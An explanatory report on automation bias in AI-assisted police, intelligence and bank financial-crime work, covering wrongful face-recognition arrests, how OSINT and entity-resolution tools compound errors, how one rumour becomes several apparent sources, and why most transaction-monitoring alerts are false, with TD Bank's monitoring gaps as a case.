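# Automation bias and human oversight in AI-assisted investigation and financial crime analysis

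## Automation bias and the units that face it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Psychologists documented it in the 1990s in studies of pilots in computerised cockpits. It now matters to police forces, intelligence agencies and banks, which use software to match faces, search public sources, link crimes and score payments, and rely on staff to catch the software's mistakes.

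In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, over a burglary 100 miles away, after face recognition software wrongly matched him to the suspect and a person reviewed and approved the match. Thames Valley Police denied that the arrest was unlawful and attributed it to the officers' "own visual assessment" that he matched the man on the CCTV footage, in a statement included in Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*.

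### Two kinds of error

An error of commission is acting on a machine's incorrect output. For example, a detective might seek a warrant for the top match in a face search even though the man in the footage is visibly younger. A bank analyst might report a customer whom a screening tool has confused with a sanctioned person with the same name, even though the screen shows two different dates of birth.

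An error of omission occurs when someone misses something because the machine did not flag it. For example, a program that groups burglaries by method leaves one out, so the detective never opens that file. Or a monitoring system gives a low score to a string of small transfers through a shop's account, so nobody at the bank looks at the account.

Errors of omission leave fewer traces than errors of commission. Someone jailed overnight over a false match can complain, sue and talk to a newspaper, and ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists such people by name. Nobody sues over a transfer that no one examined, so the public record overrepresents errors of commission and is a poor guide to which kind of error is more common. Pereu (2026), in *The danger of removing humans from AI-powered investigations*, warns of omissions in corporate inquiries, where an investigator takes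 a clean result for a finding although it may reflect only the limits of the dataset. She works for S-RM, a firm that sells investigations, and gives no data on how often this happens.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also names automation bias. It requires companies that supply high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names and, to their knowledge, the first cognitive bias in any provision of EU law. They think the duty is misplaced, or at least incomplete, because it binds the supplier, while some of the causes lie in the organisation that uses the system.

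### From cockpits to a theory of attention

Aviation adopted automation largely to reduce human error. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. They described the bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning a mental shortcut in place of careful checking.

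In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this line of work, Skitka measured how large the effect could be. Eighty students ran a simplified flight task. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map, and responded whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended an action. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail and that the other instruments never did.

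The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the instruments. Students followed these instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six, and 23.1 percent followed all six.

In the same experiment, students with the aid did better overall than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, even though the aid introduced new errors. They also underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when the true figure was 94 percent. They thought the aid fairly unreliable and had perfect instruments on the same 14-inch screen, yet they still followed it. That is some reason to doubt that a warning about a tool's fallibility will do much by itself, though students working for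 course credit had less at stake than a detective has.

Skitka considered two explanations for errors of commission. People may stop looking once the machine has given them an answer, or they may look at contrary information and give it too little weight. Showing the original footage or bank statement on the same screen as the machine's conclusion might help a reviewer who otherwise wouldn't look at it, but it would do little for one who looks and gives it too little weight.

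Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, connected this research to older work on complacency, which is poor monitoring of a machine by someone who assumes that it is working. Researchers had mostly treated the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that they overlap and that both depend on where attention goes. An operator with several tasks shifts attention from the one that the machine seems to be handling to those that nobody else will do, and so doesn't notice when the machine fails to give a warning. When the machine does give advice, the operator pays less attention to whatever might contradict it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues write in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* that incorrect advice triggers automation bias and missing advice exposes complacency.

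Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The second conclusion is a strong claim based on studies of older kinds of automation. Experiments on police officers and analysts better show how far it applies to them.

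### Why people defer

Workload is the most direct cause of automation bias, because checking the system's output competes with other work. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when manual tasks competed with the automated task for the operator's attention. Bank analysts who must clear a queue by the end of each shift face these competing demands every day.

A tool's reliability also makes the reviewer's job harder. Suppose a proper check of one output takes 20 minutes. A reviewer who checks everything will find one error about every five and a half hours if the tool is wrong six times in 100, but only one about every 33 hours if it is wrong once in 100. The better tool does less damage overall, but its reviewer learns that checking is a waste of time and gets little practice in recognising mistakes. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, also include workload and the reliability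 and consistency of the automation among the factors that affect how people monitor it.

Investigators are also more tempted to accept the answer already on the screen when checking it takes more time and effort. The students in Skitka's study only had to glance at a gauge, but an investigator may have to ring an employer for a shift record, ask another bank for statements, or wait weeks for a reply from a foreign company register.

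Some deference to a tool's output is sensible. Nobody can repeat a search through millions of photographs by hand, and a reviewer who overrules a good tool without reason makes the results worse. Deference becomes bias when the reviewer accepts a wrong output that they could have caught using information available to them.

### Neighbouring biases

Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking evidence for a belief one already holds and interpreting evidence in its favour. That belief can come from any source. For example, a detective who has suspected a man for weeks may see him in a blurred image with no help from software. Automation bias can start without a prior belief. When both occur, automation bias often comes first, as the detective suspects someone because of a machine's suggestion and confirmation bias then shapes the rest of the inquiry.

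Anchoring is the influence of a first figure on later estimates. For example, an analyst who would have rated a customer's risk at 30 out of 100 might see 80 on the screen and settle on 65. The machine's number acted as an anchor, but a colleague's number might have had the same effect. One way to isolate automation bias is to give one group a suggestion from a machine and another group the same suggestion from a person, then see whether the machine's has more influence. Real investigations almost never allow that comparison, so calling a particular wrongful arrest a case of automation bias usually requires some inference.

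Algorithm aversion, which is distrust of a machine after seeing it err, has the opposite effect from automation bias and can lead people to ignore a tool that does better than they do. Parasuraman and Riley call relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse." The same team can do both. Analysts who have seen a monitoring system raise hundreds of false alarms may close the next one without reading it fully, yet still assume that customers the system hasn't flagged are fine.

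### Three kinds of unit

Police investigators decide whom to look at, whom to arrest and what to put before a prosecutor. Their mistakes quickly harm a specific person, who may spend a night in custody, lose a job or be detained for months. Missing a link leaves an offender free to harm someone else. But police work has an outside check, because a defence lawyer or judge may eventually examine how the police identified a suspect.

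Intelligence analysts decide which people, groups and events deserve attention and how confident to be about them. Much of their material is open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is drawn from public sources such as websites, social media and registers. Their assessments inform other people's decisions, so a missed warning may lead to deaths. A mistaken claim can also spread when another agency repeats it and a third treats the repetition as a second source. The person concerned cannot object because the assessment is secret.

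Compliance teams in banks handle alerts, which are notices from a monitoring system that a customer, payment or name needs review. They decide whether to close each alert or investigate it, and after an investigation, whether to send a suspicious activity report (SAR) to the country's financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national body that receives and analyses reports of suspected crime. The FIU is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network in the United States and a unit within the National Crime Agency in the United Kingdom. A wrong report can contribute to a customer losing an account, and it takes up the FIU's time. Wrongly closing an alert lets criminal money through and may expose the bank to a fine. Banks generally may not tell customers about a SAR, even though the customer is the person best placed to correct a mistake.

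### Leads and evidence

All of these units work with leads. A lead suggests where to look next but does not prove anything by itself. Evidence is information that bears on whether a particular fact is true and that someone else can test. A face search ranks the photographs in a database by their likeness to an image, so one of them will come top even if the offender is not in the database. A match is therefore a lead and needs corroboration, which is support from evidence that does not depend on that lead, such as a phone record or a witness who never saw the match. Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council says forces should treat face matches as intelligence and not as certain proof, according to Antena 3's *L-a confundat algoritmul*, a Romanian account of Guardian reporting.

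Investigators can misread a match when they lose track of which images the search compared. Detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, received the name of a Tennessee woman, Angela Lipps, from a neighbouring force, which had run the photograph on a fake identity card through its software. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reported the chief's statement that his detectives "assumed wrongly" that the neighbouring force had also submitted the bank's surveillance pictures. A correct match to the card would have shown whose face was on it, but not who had carried it into the bank.

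The city has since acknowledged in court that its police had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training in it, but it denies that they relied on the match alone, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. A written policy may not be enough. A man suing a detective in Florence, Kentucky, over his arrest for check fraud says police policy there already allowed face matches to be used only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit and held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge has not found that the detective did what the suit alleges.

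The threshold is lower in banking because a SAR requires suspicion, not proof. An alert is a lead for the bank, the SAR is a lead for the FIU, and whatever the FIU passes on is a lead for the police. Like the Fargo detectives, the recipient at each step may assume that the sender did the checking, so an unverified output can seem more reliable as it is passed along.

### Four views on oversight

The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, which means a person must approve an output before anyone acts on it. Choudhury's arrest involved a human decision of that sort. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system, so it can weaken the safeguard itself. Opinions differ on what to do, and there are roughly four positions.

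- A person should decide on every lead that a machine produces, because only a person can weigh the context and answer for the result.
- Human review is a weak safeguard, because reviewers tend to approve what the machine puts in front of them, and no organisation should count on it without measuring how many errors it catches.
- Where alerts run to very large numbers, machines should close the low-risk ones with no person reviewing each, and staff should spend their time testing the system as a whole.
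- Some tools, or some uses of them, do harm that no reviewer can reliably prevent, and the law should bar them or confine them to narrow purposes.

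## How police and intelligence tasks are automated

Police intelligence units and national agencies follow much the same steps when they research public sources. They gather material, translate it, discard what is irrelevant, work out which records concern the same person, chart the connections and write up the result. Software can now do much of the work at every step. Errors from an early step carry over into later ones, and a reviewer who reads only the final report may be unable to detect them.

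In an invented case, detectives in Lincolnshire suspect Peter Hale, a dealer in used farm machinery, of exporting stolen tractors, and ask an analyst what public sources show about him.

### Collection

Without automation, the analyst would pick each site and type each query, searching the company register, local newspapers, auction listings and Hale's social media. A collection tool starts from Hale's name, phone number and company, queries dozens of sites and stores what they return. It also follows links from those pages, up to a limit the analyst or supplier sets.

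Some sites block automated visitors or require a login, and others may list Hale's business under his wife's surname. If the tool treats a blocked page like an empty one, the analyst sees "no results" for both. Pereu warned investigators not to mistake a clean result like this for a finding. An analyst who visited the site directly would have seen the login screen. A tool can keep that information by logging every source it tried and what happened, so the report can distinguish "searched and found nothing" from "could not search".

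Research on these tools also has gaps. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) surveyed 74 works in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* and found only two that covered the dark web, the part of the internet that needs special software to reach, in substance. None was devoted to Telegram or other encrypted messaging platforms, and none tested language models at scale on non-English open sources. They also found no system that kept snapshots of its sources, although web pages often change or vanish after collection. If Hale's tractors are for sale on a Polish site, this research gives little reason to be confident that a tool would find them.

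### Translation and filtering

Suppose the tool returns 40,000 pages and posts, many of them in Polish. An analyst would once have sent a translator the few that looked promising. Machine translation can handle all of them, and a filter then scores each result for relevance and hides those below a threshold.

The filter usually runs on the translated text, so a translation error can remove a page before anyone sees the original. For example, the Polish word *ciągnik* can mean a farm tractor or the front half of an articulated lorry. A farm tractor listing translated as "lorry" may be missing from a search for farm machinery.

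Even an accurate filter misses some relevant material. Shafee and colleagues, whose study Palmieri and colleagues include, had seven chatbots sort Twitter posts by whether they were about cybersecurity. GPT-4 achieved an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are relevant, with recall, the share of relevant items that are flagged. If both were 0.94 and 2,000 of the 40,000 pages were relevant, the filter would miss 120 relevant pages.

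*Harnessing New Technologies to Enhance Crime Analysis* (2025), the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe's summary of an expert roundtable it held, lists transcription and extracting information from long texts among the tasks that AI can take over. It adds that people must still validate the results because errors "can and will occur". When AI filters pages for relevance, checking the pages it kept won't reveal the relevant ones it discarded. The analyst would have to sample the discarded pages, and if 120 of about 38,000 were relevant, a random sample of 300 would turn up roughly one.

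### Entity resolution

Entity resolution means deciding whether two records refer to the same person. Suppose "P. Hale" appears on a company filing, a court judgment and an account on a Polish sales site. An analyst would compare the three by eye and look for a detail that confirmed or ruled out a match.

To decide whether two records describe the same person, software compares them field by field. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out a standard method in 1969. For each field, it divides how often the field agrees in records of the same person by how often it agrees in records of different people. If names agree in 95 percent of pairs from the same person and 0.01 percent of pairs from different people, the ratio for a matching name is 9,500. The software multiplies the ratios for all the fields and declares a match when the product passes a threshold.

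A large total can still be misleading in a large database. If the database covers five million people and one in 10,000 has Hale's initial and surname, that makes 500 people. If one in ten of those is about his age, and one in 25 of those lives in his county, two strangers fit on all three counts. If Hale is in the database too, three records fit and two are wrong. The real number of chance matches is likely to be higher, because the calculation treats the fields as independent, but relatives share surnames and often live near one another.

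A low threshold for matching records merges different people, so one person's profile can show another's fraud conviction, while a high threshold leaves one person's records separate, so a real conviction may never come up. If the software joins a first record to a second by a phone number, and the second to a third by an address, it may treat all three as one person even though the first and third have nothing in common. The analyst then sees a single profile and cannot tell that it was merged unless the system also displays the original records.

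Poor data makes this harder. In its January 2026 white paper on police reform, the British government complained of ageing systems, manual processes and poor data quality, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*. Language models don't necessarily solve the problem. The chatbots that Shafee and colleagues tested scored about 25 percent below specialised models at picking out the names of people, organisations and technical items in a text, which has to be done before the names can be matched.

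### Link charts and risk scores

A link chart shows people, companies, phones and addresses as points and the connections between them as lines. Analysts used to draw these charts by hand and generally knew why each line was there. Software now draws them from the resolved records and calculates which points matter. One common measure, betweenness, counts how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. A person with a high score may be a broker who connects two groups, or an accountant who files tax returns for both.

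It may also indicate an earlier mistake. Suppose the software has merged Hale with another man, and each man knows ten people who have no contact with the other man's ten. The merged Hale lies on all 100 shortest paths between the two groups, so he appears on the chart as the key figure in a network that doesn't exist.

A risk score reduces information about a person to one number. The software might add points for each link to a known offender, each hostile news article and each earlier intelligence report, using weights that the supplier chose or that a model learned from past cases. A detective who ranked suspects without the score could give reasons and answer questions about them. The score can count the same fact more than once, for instance when an intelligence report repeats an article. If the past cases consist of arrests, the model also learns where police have looked before, so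 a high score may partly reflect earlier police attention. Crime linkage tools similarly assess connections between offences, and a face search can add another connection to a chart of a suspect's links.

People also plant false material. A rival could post accusations against Hale, or Hale could pay for articles that praise his firm. Palmieri and colleagues cite a study that classed 9 percent of 1.96 million Twitter posts from 48 OSINT communities as misinformation. They also describe an experiment in which Ranade and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write fake reports on cyber threats. Ten professional threat hunters judged the fakes to be true about as often as the real reports, and extraction software added the fakes to a database of threats and their connections. Ten people are too few to give a reliable rate, but forgers can now use language models that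 write far better than GPT-2.

### Summaries and agents

At the end of the inquiry, the analyst would write an assessment and decide which document supported each sentence. A language model, a program that generates text by predicting likely continuations, can draft the assessment in seconds, but it can also produce hallucinations, which are statements with no basis in the material. West Midlands Police used output from Microsoft's Copilot that referred to a football match that never took place.

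Many systems try to prevent this through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant passages and the model then writes from them, with citations. But a citation can point to a real page that doesn't support the sentence. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't help either. Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, points out in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that the explanation may be as much a product of text generation as the answer. Thorne is concerned with provenance, the record of where information came from and how someone obtained it. A court may ask for that record long after the inquiry has ended.

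An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps using tools such as searches and database queries. It typically works in a loop in which the model writes down the next step, runs a search and uses the result to choose the step after that. In Hale's case, it might find his company, look up the other directors and then search for each of them.

An early mistake in the loop can affect every later step. If the agent picks the wrong Hale at the second step, everything that follows may be accurate information about the wrong man, and because the pieces fit together, the identification will look stronger. Small error rates also compound. If each of 20 steps is right 98 percent of the time and errors are independent, only about two runs in three will be free of error. A reviewer needs the log of each step as well as the finished report to find the fault.

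### Grades for sources and information

Police and intelligence services have long had ways to avoid mistaking a weak claim for a strong one. UK police forces record intelligence on a form known as the 3x5x2, after the number of options in each of its three parts.

| Part of the form | Options |
|---|---|
| Source | 1, reliable; 2, untested; 3, not reliable |
| Information | A, known directly to the source; B, known indirectly but corroborated; C, known indirectly; D, not known; E, suspected to be false |
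| Handling | P, lawful sharing permitted; C, lawful sharing permitted with conditions |

The form grades the source separately from the information because reliable people sometimes repeat gossip and unreliable people sometimes witness crimes. A report from a trusted informant who heard something in a pub might be graded 1C, while a report from a stranger who claims to have seen a theft might be graded 2A.

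In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for finished analysis rather than assigning a letter code to each report. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. The directive also assigns probability ranges to words, so "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. It separates confidence in a judgement from the likelihood of the event, so an analyst with excellent sources can have high confidence that an attack is unlikely. Analysts may not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

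A summary can remove all of this information. Each 3x5x2 grade applies to one report, but a language model may combine five reports into one paragraph. It may also shorten "An untested source claims, on an unknown basis, that Hale sells stolen tractors" to "Hale reportedly sells stolen tractors", and the next summary may drop "reportedly". The handling code can be lost in the same way, which could expose an informant. Software could prevent much of this by storing the grade with each claim and printing it beside the sentence.

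### How one rumour becomes three sources

An anonymous user of a farming forum writes that Hale sells stolen tractors. An analyst would grade the post 2D, because the source is untested and nobody knows where the user got the claim. A local news blog repeats the claim and credits "people in the trade". A company that sells background reports on directors copies the blog into its profile of Hale, and a site that publishes machine-written crime news turns the profile into an article. The forum's moderator then deletes the original post.

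A week later, the collection tool finds the blog, the profile and the article. Their addresses, dates and wording differ, so software that removes duplicates by comparing text keeps all three. The language model writes that "multiple sources link Hale to stolen tractors" and cites them. An analyst who relies on that sentence may now grade the information B, "known indirectly but corroborated", although all three pages depend on the same post.

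Suppose detectives had put the chance of Hale's guilt at 10 percent, and a post like this is twice as likely to appear if he is guilty as if he is innocent. The post should raise their estimate to about 18 percent. Three independent posts of the same quality would raise it to 47 percent, but copies of the first post should leave it at 18 percent.

An ordinary citation check wouldn't catch the mistake, because all three pages exist and contain the claim. The analyst has to find out where each page got the claim, which may mean phoning the blogger. If nobody does this and the unit files the summary in the police database, the next search can return the summary as a fourth source.

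### What researchers have tested

Palmieri and colleagues coded 48 of their 74 works in full and recorded whether each had measured hallucination. More than 20 works named it as a concern, but only one gave a rate for an OSINT system working on OSINT data.

That system combined Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, with retrieval from a purpose-built collection of documents. Its developer, Allam, reported that 4 percent of its output was hallucinated and 96 percent of its citations were accurate. At that hallucination rate, a report with 50 factual claims would contain two without support. The system also failed to complete 11 percent of its tasks. The collection was private, so nobody else can repeat the test. It was also well curated, so Palmieri and colleagues treat the 4 percent figure as the best case. Newer models may do better, but messy or hostile sources could raise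 the rate.

The type of test also affects how capable these systems appear. GPT-4o scored 91.25 percent on a multiple-choice cybersecurity exam, while 30 human experts averaged 72.24 percent. CyberThreat-Eval instead tested models on tasks modelled on analysts' daily work. The models had to sort 488 articles, research 55 web addresses in depth and draft reports for experts to judge, and none was adequate across all three stages. An agency that bought a tool because of its exam score would know little about how it would perform in an inquiry like the one into Hale.

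Agents have had the least demanding tests. The two most developed systems in the survey ran only on material that their developers assumed to be genuine, and neither came with accuracy figures for name extraction. Palmieri, the survey's first author, built one of them.

Human oversight received little attention. Fourteen works focused mainly on collection and only four on human review, and no study of an agent tested whether oversight worked. Mukhopadhyay and Luther proposed checkpoints at which a person must confirm or override the agent before it continues, which would at least give that person a chance to notice the wrong Hale at the second step. But the person checking may not know language models well. In another study, ten security professionals gave median ratings of four out of five for their experience of threat intelligence and two for their familiarity with language models.

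Palmieri and colleagues conclude that language models should help with collection and sorting while analysts remain responsible for verification, reporting and support for decisions. The recommendation is cautious, but their survey offers no evidence that analysts in that role would catch the models' errors. They chose the surveyed works by hand, so another team might have assembled a different set, and 14 of the works concern unrelated subjects such as surgery and quantum computing.

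### What investigators asked for

Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, asked criminal investigators at one UK agency what they wanted from an AI tool. A senior manager picked three teams and invited their members. Twelve people gave interviews and another responded in writing. The researchers could take notes but not record the interviews. They drew 827 separate requirements from their notes. Confidentiality prevents them from describing the tool's functions in detail.

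The investigators had more data than they could handle, some of it distressing, and wanted less manual work. One complained that an existing tool produced many false positives, which are cases flagged by mistake. They wanted speed but valued accuracy more, and one defined accuracy as understanding context "like a human can". They asked for a summary report that explained the output, perhaps with a confidence score, and one wanted the tool to indicate when it was unsure. Several expected a person to check the results. One also wanted the option to make decisions manually, and some were willing to explain their corrections so that the tool could improve.

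Not all of these requests make errors easier to catch. One investigator thought a summary need only list what the tool had found and a few key elements to go back and review. That would send the reviewer to material the tool had already selected, and the list would not show what the tool had left out. A confidence score could anchor the reviewer's judgment. It could also blur the distinction in Directive 203, since a reader may take "80 percent" as the chance that a suspect is guilty when it is the chance that the software has classified a message correctly.

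Nowack and colleagues address omissions by running several models for each type of criminal activity, so that one may catch what another misses. This will probably produce more false positives for investigators to clear. Their study shows what 13 people at one agency wanted, but not whether they would notice when the tool was wrong.

### Adoption in 2026

Intelligence agencies disclose much less about their tools than police forces do, so most of the public evidence on adoption concerns policing. In England and Wales, each chief officer decides which AI tools their force uses, and the January white paper found that use varied markedly between forces.

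The government launched PoliceAI, a national centre for AI in policing, on 10 June 2026, with £75 million over three years. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, hosts the centre, which has about 50 employees according to the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time*. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists its first-year priorities, which include tools to assemble case files, analyse CCTV and phone data, and help with disclosure, the duty to give the defence relevant material. PoliceAI will test products and help forces adopt them, but it won't run them in daily policing, and chief officers will still decide what to do with their output.

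Much of the demand for automation comes from the volume of material. The average fraud case contains over four million documents, according to the government's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. One person reading a document a minute would need about 67,000 hours, or roughly 40 working years, to read them all. People therefore cannot realistically make a decision on every document in such a case, with or without AI. But a disclosure tool that misses one document could deprive a defendant of the evidence that would clear him.

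In *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the government reported that software in an early trial had reviewed 800 hours of footage from a kidnapping case in three hours, which led to an early guilty plea. It didn't report how much relevant footage the software missed. PoliceAI will run pilots in up to ten forces during 2026–27 and extend the tools to all forces in 2027, which leaves little time to learn from the pilots. The government has promised independent tests of the models for accuracy and bias, but testing a model alone won't measure how often officers catch its mistakes. It has also promised a public registry of police AI tools, with a first version by autumn 2026.

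Police also plan to share far more intelligence across the UK, and tools under development with Palantir, an American data analysis company, would let investigators use AI on mobile phone data, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026). With wider sharing, a claim that has lost its grade could reach many more readers. In the United States, Fairfax County Police in Virginia use AI to analyse jail calls and surveillance video and to identify vehicles by features other than their number plates, according to one of the department's majors, who spoke on a podcast from Police1, a police news site. Oracle, which sells software to police, sponsored the episode.

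Two days before PoliceAI launched, IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reported that police in England and Wales had paused using AI in court statements because of concerns about accuracy. In October, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, said forces had referred officers and staff to it for allegedly using AI in ways that force policy did not allow. It was running two investigations into possible gross misconduct and warned that some officers might not know the rules.

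London Assembly member Marina Ahmad argues that newer officers who leave the work of trawling through evidence to AI may never learn to scrutinise its answers, because officers become experts partly by doing that work themselves. Her report, described in LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'*, recommends that they continue to do some of it by hand.

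## How financial crime analysis is automated

Unlike a detective, who usually starts with a crime or a suspect, a bank starts with millions of payments, nearly all of them legitimate. Software picks out the few that staff will review. Staff therefore depend on the software before they open a file, because they will probably never see what it doesn't flag.

### From payment to report

Suppose a hair salon in Leeds told its bank to expect about £8,000 a month, mostly in card payments. One week it deposits £9,500 in cash, and two days later it sends £9,000 to a company that sells mobile phones.

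Transaction monitoring software checks payments against rules, models or both. A rule, which banks often call a scenario, sets a condition in advance. For example, it might flag any small business that deposits over £5,000 in cash in a week and sends most of it out within three days. A model learns from past cases and gives each payment or account a score, and the bank chooses the score above which the software raises an alert. An analyst can read a rule and see why it raised an alert, but can't tell which facts led to a score of 83 unless the supplier has added a way to show them.

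Both methods rely on labels that other systems attach to the payment and the customer. The rule will catch the salon only if one system has coded the deposit as cash and another has listed the salon as a small business. If either label is wrong, the rule doesn't fire and no error message appears.

An alert may then pass through three levels of review, according to Whitmore (2026), a former financial crime director at NatWest. At levels 1 and 2, staff gather data and decide whether to close the alert or pass it on. At level 3, an investigator examines it in depth and makes the final decision. A level 1 analyst might see that the salon has never deposited this much cash before. A level 2 analyst might find that the phone company is six weeks old, and the investigator might discover that four other salons are paying it too.

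The final decision is whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). American banks must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it involves criminal money, is designed to evade reporting rules, or has no apparent lawful purpose or reasonable explanation. They generally have 30 days to file after first detecting facts that may justify a report, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), its settlement with TD Bank.

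Level 3 investigators see only what levels 1 and 2 send them. If the first analyst decides that the salon had a good week and closes the alert, the people best able to spot the pattern won't see it unless a quality check happens to select it.

Software is also taking over parts of the review. Triage means sorting alerts into those to close and those to investigate further, and Whitmore writes that some firms use machine learning to close obvious false positives. This is called automatic closure when no person reviews the alert. AI agents can also collect account data, analyse the people and companies on the other side of each payment, and draft the case notes and the SAR. Whitmore sees little dispute about using AI to prepare decisions, but he asks what will stop firms from automating the decisions as well to cut costs. Preparation also affects the decision, because a reviewer is less likely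 to become suspicious if the agent leaves the phone company's age out of the file.

### Screening names

Sanctions screening searches for named people and organisations rather than patterns. Governments publish lists of those whose assets banks must freeze. For years, the main British list was the Consolidated List, which the Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation maintained. The UK Sanctions List replaced it in January 2026. Banks compare these lists with the names of new and existing customers and the names on payments.

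An exact comparison would miss too many matches, because the list might have "Yusuf Haddad" where a passport has "Youssef Hadad". One common technique counts the single-letter additions, removals and changes needed to turn one spelling into the other (four in this case) and raises an alert if the count is low enough. A looser setting catches more spelling variations but also flags more unrelated people with similar names.

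An analyst then compares other details, such as dates of birth and nationalities, much as police software does to match records of the same person. Payments are harder to check than customers because a payment often includes little more than a name.

### Why most alerts can be false

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the thing sought is present. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,100 are laundering, a base rate of 0.11 percent. Suppose also that its software flags 80 percent of the laundering payments (its sensitivity, or recall) and 1 percent of the legitimate ones (its false positive rate). The sensitivity and false positive rate are invented.

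The software raises 880 true alerts. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 998,900 legitimate payments, which adds 9,989 false alerts. Only 8.1 percent of the 10,869 alerts are true.

Now suppose reviewers correctly close every false alert but also close 20 percent of the true ones.

| Outcome | Laundering payments | Legitimate payments |
|---|---|---|
| Software raises no alert | 220 | 988,911 |
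| Reviewers close the alert | 176 | 9,989 |
| Bank reports the payment | 704 | 0 |
| Total | 1,100 | 998,900 |

The bank misses 36 percent of the laundering payments (396 of 1,100). Its reviewers still decide 98.4 percent of alerts correctly, but a reviewer who closed every alert unread would be right on 91.9 percent of them. A bank that measures its reviewers by overall accuracy will therefore learn almost nothing about how much laundering they let through.

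The 220 payments that the software missed are also much harder to find than the 176 that reviewers dismissed. A random sample of 100 closed alerts would contain about two mistakes. Among payments with no alert, only about one in 4,500 is laundering, so even a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

Detecting all laundering would raise the share of alerts that are true from 8.1 percent to only 9.9 percent. Cutting the false positive rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to 47 percent. Banks therefore have good reason to reduce false positives, but the easy ways to do so, such as raising a threshold or dropping a rule, usually lose true alerts too.

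People in the industry often claim that over 90 percent of alerts are false, but this claim has not been traced to primary data. Whitmore gives no rate, and neither do the enforcement documents on TD Bank, NatWest and Starling. The figures above give 91.9 percent, which makes the claim plausible but is not evidence for it, because those figures are invented.

Starling, a British online bank, provides a partial check on it, though only for name screening. In February 2023 the bank rescreened its 3.5 million active customers and got about 48,000 alerts, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, fined it. Britain's Consolidated List had 3,088 people on it. Even if all of them had banked with Starling and each had raised one alert, about 94 percent of the alerts would have been false. The share could be lower if Starling also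 used other countries' lists or if one person could raise several alerts. Starling then checked 3,988,143 past payments and got 795,712 alerts, or about one for every five payments. The FCA doesn't report how many alerts were true in either exercise.

### Payments that the software never checked

The worked example assumes that the software examines every payment. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, did not monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* If laundering had been spread evenly across TD's transactions, a detector with 80 percent sensitivity on the transactions it examined would have caught only about 6 percent of the laundering.

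Much of the gap came from missing transaction codes. TD's software needed a code to recognise each type of payment, and it lacked the codes to monitor 98 percent of domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House, the network that carries American wages, bills and many payments from apps such as Venmo. FinCEN found that staff had proposed a rule for these transfers in 2012 and that a senior manager had rejected it. A 2017 review reported that no such monitoring was in place. Later reviews reported that the software covered the network, but it covered only international transfers. Nobody tested which payments reached the software. TD has admitted the facts in its plea agreements with the Justice Department but neither admits nor denies the rest of FinCEN's account.

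Monitoring software can also cover a payment but be almost unable to flag it. TD applied rules designed for bank wires to Zelle, a service for sending money by phone. One rule required an account to receive at least two transfers totalling $10,000 within five business days. But Zelle limited transactions to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days, so a single sender could trigger the rule only by sending the full 30-day limit within five business days. In 2021, an analyst investigating possible human trafficking found that many of the accounts used Zelle or similar services. An employee had spotted the activity and reported it by hand, but the software had raised no alert.

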